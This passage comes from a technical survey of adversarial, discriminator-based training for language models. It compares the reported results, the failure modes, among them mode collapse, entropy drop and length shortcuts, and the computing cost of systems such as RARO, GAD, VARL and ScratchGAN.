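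They tested RARO on a puzzle called Countdown, in which four numbers have to be combined to make 24, on general mathematics, and on poems. For the poems, GPT-5 judged how often the model's version was better than the expert's. The table gives the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown and a 7-billion-parameter model on the other two tasks:

| Training | Countdown | Mathematics | Poems better than the expert's |
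|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| MLE on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Reward for reasoning that makes the expert's answer likely | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reward for correct answers | 57.7% | 66.2% | Not applicable |

RARO performed nearly as well as training with a correctness check in Countdown, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. It was nearly nine points behind in mathematics, where checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem.

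The MLE model learned from answers without any reasoning, so RARO's lead over it includes the benefit of reasoning. The model in the third row allows a fairer comparison between likelihood and a discriminator, because it also learns to reason and trains on its own samples. Its reward is the probability it gives to the expert's answer after reasoning, so the reward depends on a single recorded answer. RARO's critic judges the answer that the model wrote. The gap between these two models was eight points in mathematics and 21 in poetry, where the most answers are acceptable.

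The critic has to reason for this to work. When it judged without reasoning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 35.9% of the mathematics problems, compared with 35.7% with MLE and 41.3% with the full system. This may help explain why the discriminator alone did not improve bug fixing for Damani and colleagues, since theirs outputs a score without reasoning first. The task matters too, because Bou and colleagues found that a discriminator did as well as a correctness reward on multiplication and a coding puzzle.

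The trained critic is also useful for choosing among finished answers, similar to the classifiers that Deng and colleagues used to reweight samples. Cai and colleagues generated 16 answers to each mathematics problem with the 1.5-billion-parameter RARO model and used the critic to pick one through a knockout tournament. This raised accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%.

The main poetry results measure only quality, so they do not show whether the poems became more alike. VARL's experiments with stories show that a model can score well with a judge while its outputs become less varied. RARO's critic compares each poem with an expert's, which should expose overused features, but because it also rewards ties, a model can still succeed with a reliable formula.

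### Matching fixed features instead

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to match examples without training a discriminator alongside it. The method uses a network to turn whole answers into lists of numbers, or features, and rewards the model for samples that bring the statistics of these features closer to those of the examples. As in a GAN, the reward applies to answers that the model wrote itself.

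On two kinds of coding task and on translation, the method, which trains the model on its own output, was more accurate than MLE fine-tuning and about as accurate as training on a checkable reward. It also had a lower loss on held-out examples than either. GOLD and several early text GANs improved quality too, but with a higher held-out loss.

Damani and colleagues object that a fixed set of features can match only the properties it captures. If the model develops a new habit that the features miss, the reward does not discourage it, whereas a discriminator that continues to train can learn to detect it.

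## How stable training is, and what makes it fail

A discriminator that keeps training can respond to new patterns in the generator's output, but its training also changes the generator's reward from step to step. In maximum-likelihood training (MLE), the loss function stays fixed, so a developer can compare losses on the same held-out text across steps and stop when the loss starts to rise.

In adversarial training, the generator's average score can fall because the generator has got worse or because the discriminator has got better. When building ScratchGAN, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues tried to measure progress using the discriminator. Its probabilities were unreliable for this, because it could give useful feedback even when they were far from 1 for real text and 0 for generated text. Scoring a generator with a group of discriminators failed when the group was not improving. They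 relied instead on the Fréchet distance between generated and real text.

### The best reply to a frozen discriminator

The generator and discriminator take turns training, so the discriminator is fixed while the generator updates. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) traced mode collapse to this alternation. The generator does best against a fixed discriminator by putting all its probability on the single output that the discriminator scores highest.

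Suppose people write plain captions 60% of the time and playful ones 40%, and a generator writes playful ones only 30% of the time. An ideal discriminator gives a playful caption 0.57 and a plain one 0.46. The generator now averages 0.49, and it could average 0.57 by writing nothing but playful captions. The frozen scores contain no sign that it should stop at 40%. Only the discriminator's next update lowers the score for playful captions. If each network trains almost to its best reply before the other moves, the result is a cycle:

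| Generator's share of playful captions | Ideal score, plain | Ideal score, playful | Generator's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.46 | 0.57 | Only playful captions |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.29 | Only plain captions |
| 1% | 0.38 | 0.98 | Only playful captions |

The generator swings between the two types and never settles at 40%. Metz and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where players who take turns adjusting their strategies by fixed steps don't converge either.

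They also describe every ordinary generator update as a partial collapse, but the first small step in the example, from 30% towards 40%, is an improvement. If the discriminator updates after each such step, the two scores converge to 0.5 as the generator reaches 40%. The damage therefore depends on how far the generator moves between discriminator updates.

Metz and colleagues demonstrated the cycle on two-dimensional points grouped in eight clusters around a circle. An ordinary GAN moved from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time. Training needed no policy gradient because the generator produced continuous numbers, so the cycling must have come from the game between the generator and the discriminator.

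Their remedy, unrolling, simulates several future discriminator updates and includes the discriminator's reaction in the generator's gradient. With ten simulated updates, the generator covered all eight clusters. In a harder test, each image stacked three handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, which gives 1,000 possible combinations:

| Size of discriminator relative to generator | Combinations produced, ordinary GAN | Combinations produced, ten simulated updates |
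|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 817 |

Unrolling helped in both cases, but doubling the size of the discriminator helped more. *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017) describes a way to anticipate the discriminator's reaction with less computation, by penalising the generator when the discriminator's gradient is large. A large gradient means that the discriminator can still easily improve. Both methods need gradients to pass from the discriminator into the generator's samples, and sampling words blocks those gradients.

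Another option is to train the discriminator for several steps before each generator step. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tried five discriminator steps per generator step on text, without success, perhaps because the discriminator became too strong for the generator.

### The drop in entropy

Caccia and colleagues found that their text GAN's loss on held-out text jumped as soon as they switched from MLE pretraining to adversarial updates. They interpreted the jump as a drastic fall in entropy. Held-out loss measures coverage and can also rise for other reasons, but a fall in entropy fits their other finding, that adversarial training made the generator's text more predictable without improving the trade-off between quality and variety.

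The LeakGAN paper proposed a higher temperature during training to keep the output varied. Caccia and colleagues trained 30 GANs that differed only in training temperature and found that higher temperatures led to less variety. The generator adapts to the setting. If a higher temperature halves its raw scores during training, it can learn scores twice as large, and its output becomes too predictable when the halving stops.

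The adversarial game may not be the only cause of the drop. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) compared policy-gradient training on an informative reward with training on a reward that was the same for every translation. It concludes that much of the reported benefit of policy-gradient training probably comes from side effects, such as putting more probability on the words that were already most likely.

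A constant reward can still change a model, because each update depends on which caption the program draws. Suppose a generator gives two captions a probability of 50% each, both earn a reward of 1, and the program takes a step of size 1. If it draws the first caption, that caption's raw score rises by 0.5 and the other's falls by 0.5, so the probabilities become 73% and 27%. If it draws the second, they become 27% and 73%. The average change in the raw scores is zero, but either draw leaves the generator less varied.

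Subtracting the average reward removes this effect when the reward is exactly constant, but random differences between scores still shift probability in the same way. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) offers a milder interpretation of the constant-reward result. Gains were small when the training and test texts came from the same domain, so an informative reward had little room to show an advantage.

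In text GANs, the drop in entropy could come from at least three sources: the adversarial game, noise in the policy gradient, and objectives that barely penalise a missed mode. The recording by Caccia and colleagues does not distinguish between them.

### Variation between runs and between settings

Semeniuta and colleagues chose the best of 100 settings for each model and then retrained it seven times. These are the Fréchet distances from real sentences, where lower is better:

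| Model | Average over seven runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| MLE | 0.273 | 0.001 |
| SeqGAN-reinforce | 0.316 | 0.005 |
| SeqGAN-rollouts | 0.348 | 0.006 |
| SeqGAN-step | 0.364 | 0.010 |
| GAN with smooth blends of words | 1.464 | 0.087 |

The GANs varied at least five times as much as MLE on this measure, though all the standard deviations except the last are small compared with the gaps between the models. But on the language-model score, SeqGAN-reinforce varied less than MLE, with a standard deviation of 0.36 against 1.3.

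The instability was clearer in the search over settings. Among the 30 best trials of each model, the GANs' results varied much more than MLE's, and the best result usually depended partly on a lucky random seed.

The generator's lowest learning rate gave the best Fréchet distance, but Semeniuta and colleagues say that training at this rate amounts to no adversarial training. Some of the stability across the seven reruns therefore probably comes from the underlying MLE model.

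ScratchGAN has no MLE stage, so its stability has to come from other design choices. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues started from a plain design and added one component at a time. Larger batches improved the Fréchet distance most, followed by regularising the discriminator. With the best settings, 50 runs from different random seeds had an average distance of 0.018 (standard deviation 0.0008), and none diverged or collapsed. These runs are the best evidence that adversarial training on text can be reliable.

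When the researchers varied the settings as well, the average was 0.021 and the standard deviation was 0.0056, seven times as large. They drew the settings from ranges in which every run had given good results. Some of these ranges were wide, but the batch size was always 512 or 768, so the test doesn't cover the small batches that they had identified as the main problem.

### Warm-up and the balance between the networks

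Chi and colleagues tested what happens when the two networks start out unevenly matched. In their distillation system, GAD, both networks have a warm-up before the adversarial stage. Chi and colleagues removed each warm-up in turn, using the student with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | Chat prompts | Average of the three other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| MLE fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD with both warm-ups | 50.8 | 50.0 |
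| GAD without the student's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

When the student skipped its warm-up, its answers were so unlike GPT-5-Chat's that the discriminator could easily tell them apart, and the student gained less from the feedback. When the discriminator skipped its warm-up, it started untrained against a student that had already learned from GPT-5-Chat. That student barely improved on its warm-up result and ended slightly below plain MLE fine-tuning.

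A larger discriminator did not help either. When Chi and colleagues gave the 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, its score on chat prompts fell from 48.9 to 47.8. For the 7-billion student, a discriminator twice as large made almost no difference (50.5 against 50.8). Replacing the paired comparison with the original GAN loss, which scores each answer separately, lowered the smaller student's score by a point. They do not report how much these scores vary between repeated runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

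Feedback can also fail late in training, when the generator's answers become as good as the expert's and the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. Cai and colleagues observed this in an early version of RARO, their system for learning to reason. As the model approached the expert's level, the critic's judgments became close to random and training became unstable.

This is why the final critic compares two answers and can declare a tie. Without ties, it would have to guess between equally good answers. Eight equally good answers to one question would then earn about four rewards of 1 and four of 0, and the policy gradient would make half of them more likely and the other half less likely for no reason. If the critic declares eight ties, all the answers earn the same reward and the model doesn't change.

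### Shortcuts through length

Chi and colleagues also ran the frozen-discriminator experiment on a large model. They trained a student by MLE, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes through the data. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the student's reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat averaged 329 on chat prompts. The frozen discriminator evidently gave high scores to long answers and had never been trained on any this long. When the discriminator kept training, the student's answers did not grow this way at any point in the run of about 2,400 steps.

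Continued training did not remove the drift entirely, since the GAD students' answers to chat prompts still ended up longer than the teacher's.

Damani and colleagues had a related problem with VARL, which combines a discriminator with a reward for success. In one version, the discriminator scored whole stories and relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. The cause may be the same as in the caption example. If the model's stories are longer than people's, a discriminator that relies on length gives short stories higher scores. The model then shortens its stories beyond the human average, and the discriminator starts giving long stories higher scores. This version also won fewer comparisons with human stories.

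Training became steadier and rewards rose when the discriminator received only short summaries, as in the main version of VARL. But the discriminator can then no longer correct anything the summaries leave out, including length.

ScratchGAN's discriminator had the opposite fault of giving too little weight to length, and the generator avoided both short and long sentences. The discriminator read each sentence word by word, so it could in principle have counted the words, but it did not learn to. After de Masson d'Autume and colleagues added a signal marking each word's position, the lengths matched real news much better, though the sentences were still slightly too short.

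### Keeping old mistakes in view

A discriminator that trains only on the generator's latest output can lose its ability to detect earlier faults. Ma and colleagues give the example of a student that invents facts and then, after an update, starts refusing to answer. The student outputs used to train the discriminator are now mostly refusals, so nothing in its training keeps the score for invented facts low, and the student may go back to inventing them.

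Their version of GAD draws half of the discriminator's training pairs from a pool of 4,096 recent ones. The student still learns only from its newest answers. Ma and colleagues measured how often the discriminator ranked GPT-5-Chat's answer above the student's, just before each of 748 updates:

| Discriminator accuracy | Newest answers only | Half from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.894 | 0.903 |
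| Standard deviation over the run | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Lowest value | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Times below 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

Accuracy below 0.5 means the discriminator usually scored the student's answers above the teacher's, so it rewarded whatever the student had just started doing. This happened less often with the pool. In both runs, the discriminator could still identify the teacher's answer about nine times in ten, so neither run came near the theoretical equilibrium, where it could do no better than chance.

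These figures come from one run of each method, and the runs used different students as well as different discriminators. The gain in quality, 1 to 2 points on average, has better support because Ma and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds per student. But they could not show that the steadier discriminator caused the gain. When the two final discriminators scored the same 1,024 answers, their rankings within each prompt had an average correlation of 0.80, so the pool had changed the reward only moderately.

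The pool covers only the last 16 steps, about 2% of adversarial training, so it no longer contains a fault that disappeared 50 steps ago. Damani and colleagues take half of the discriminator's generated examples from recent answers and half from a random sample of all earlier successful ones. Cai and colleagues store every past answer. However, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues found no benefit from training against earlier versions of ScratchGAN. Its discriminator had a learning rate about 100 times the generator's on news, so it may have relearned old faults quickly enough without them.

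### Two sources of failure

The experiments separate some failures of the policy gradient from failures of the adversarial game between generator and discriminator. The eight-cluster test cycled even though it used no policy gradient. Policy-gradient training on a constant reward involves no game, yet it can still make output more predictable. Answer lengths also grew out of control when the discriminator was frozen, which removed the game. Continuing to train the discriminator fixed this because it could then give long answers lower scores.

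Each remedy that recurs in the successful systems addresses one of the two sources, or the connection between them:

| Remedy | Where it appears | Problem it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Many samples per update | ScratchGAN (512 or 768 sentences), GAD (2,048 answers), VARL (1,024 answers) | Noise in the policy gradient |
| Rewards with an upper and a lower limit | ScratchGAN, VARL, RARO | A single sample dominating an update |
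| A warm-up for the discriminator | GAD, VARL | Uninformative scores at the start |
| Limits on the discriminator | ScratchGAN (regularisation), VARL (no update while its accuracy is 80% or more) | A discriminator that memorises its data or gets too far ahead |
| Comparison with a real answer to the same prompt | GAD, RARO | Unstable scores for single answers |
| Old samples for the discriminator | Ma and colleagues' version of GAD, VARL, RARO | Forgetting and cycling |

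A low learning rate for the generator is nearly as common. Chi and colleagues used a rate five times lower for GAD's adversarial stage than for MLE fine-tuning, and VARL trained its generator at a rate 40 times lower than in its MLE stage. Low rates reduce the harm from noise in the policy gradient and give the discriminator time to adapt to the generator's changes. They also keep the generator close to its MLE starting point, which limits what adversarial training can add.

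Damani and colleagues used all of these measures except the paired comparison, and they say that their engineering effort reduced instability but did not eliminate it.

### The cost compared with MLE

MLE needs one pass of one network over each reference answer, whereas GAD generates eight answers for every prompt and then trains two networks on them. GAD took about 30 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs (480 GPU-hours) to distill GPT-5-Chat into the 14-billion-parameter student. Training time relative to MLE varies widely between systems. SelfGAN took 13 times as long as MLE on summaries, and SeqGAN took about 50 times as long for one pass through the data.

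Some remedies add little computation. Keeping a pool of old answers requires no extra discriminator training, because the old pairs replace new ones. RARO saves memory by using one network for both roles. Large batches and the search for settings, however, take a lot of computation. Each ScratchGAN run took one to five days on a single processor, and Caccia and colleagues gave their GAN six times as many trials as MLE. If each GAN trial also takes ten times as long, the GAN search uses 60 times as much computing time as the MLE search.
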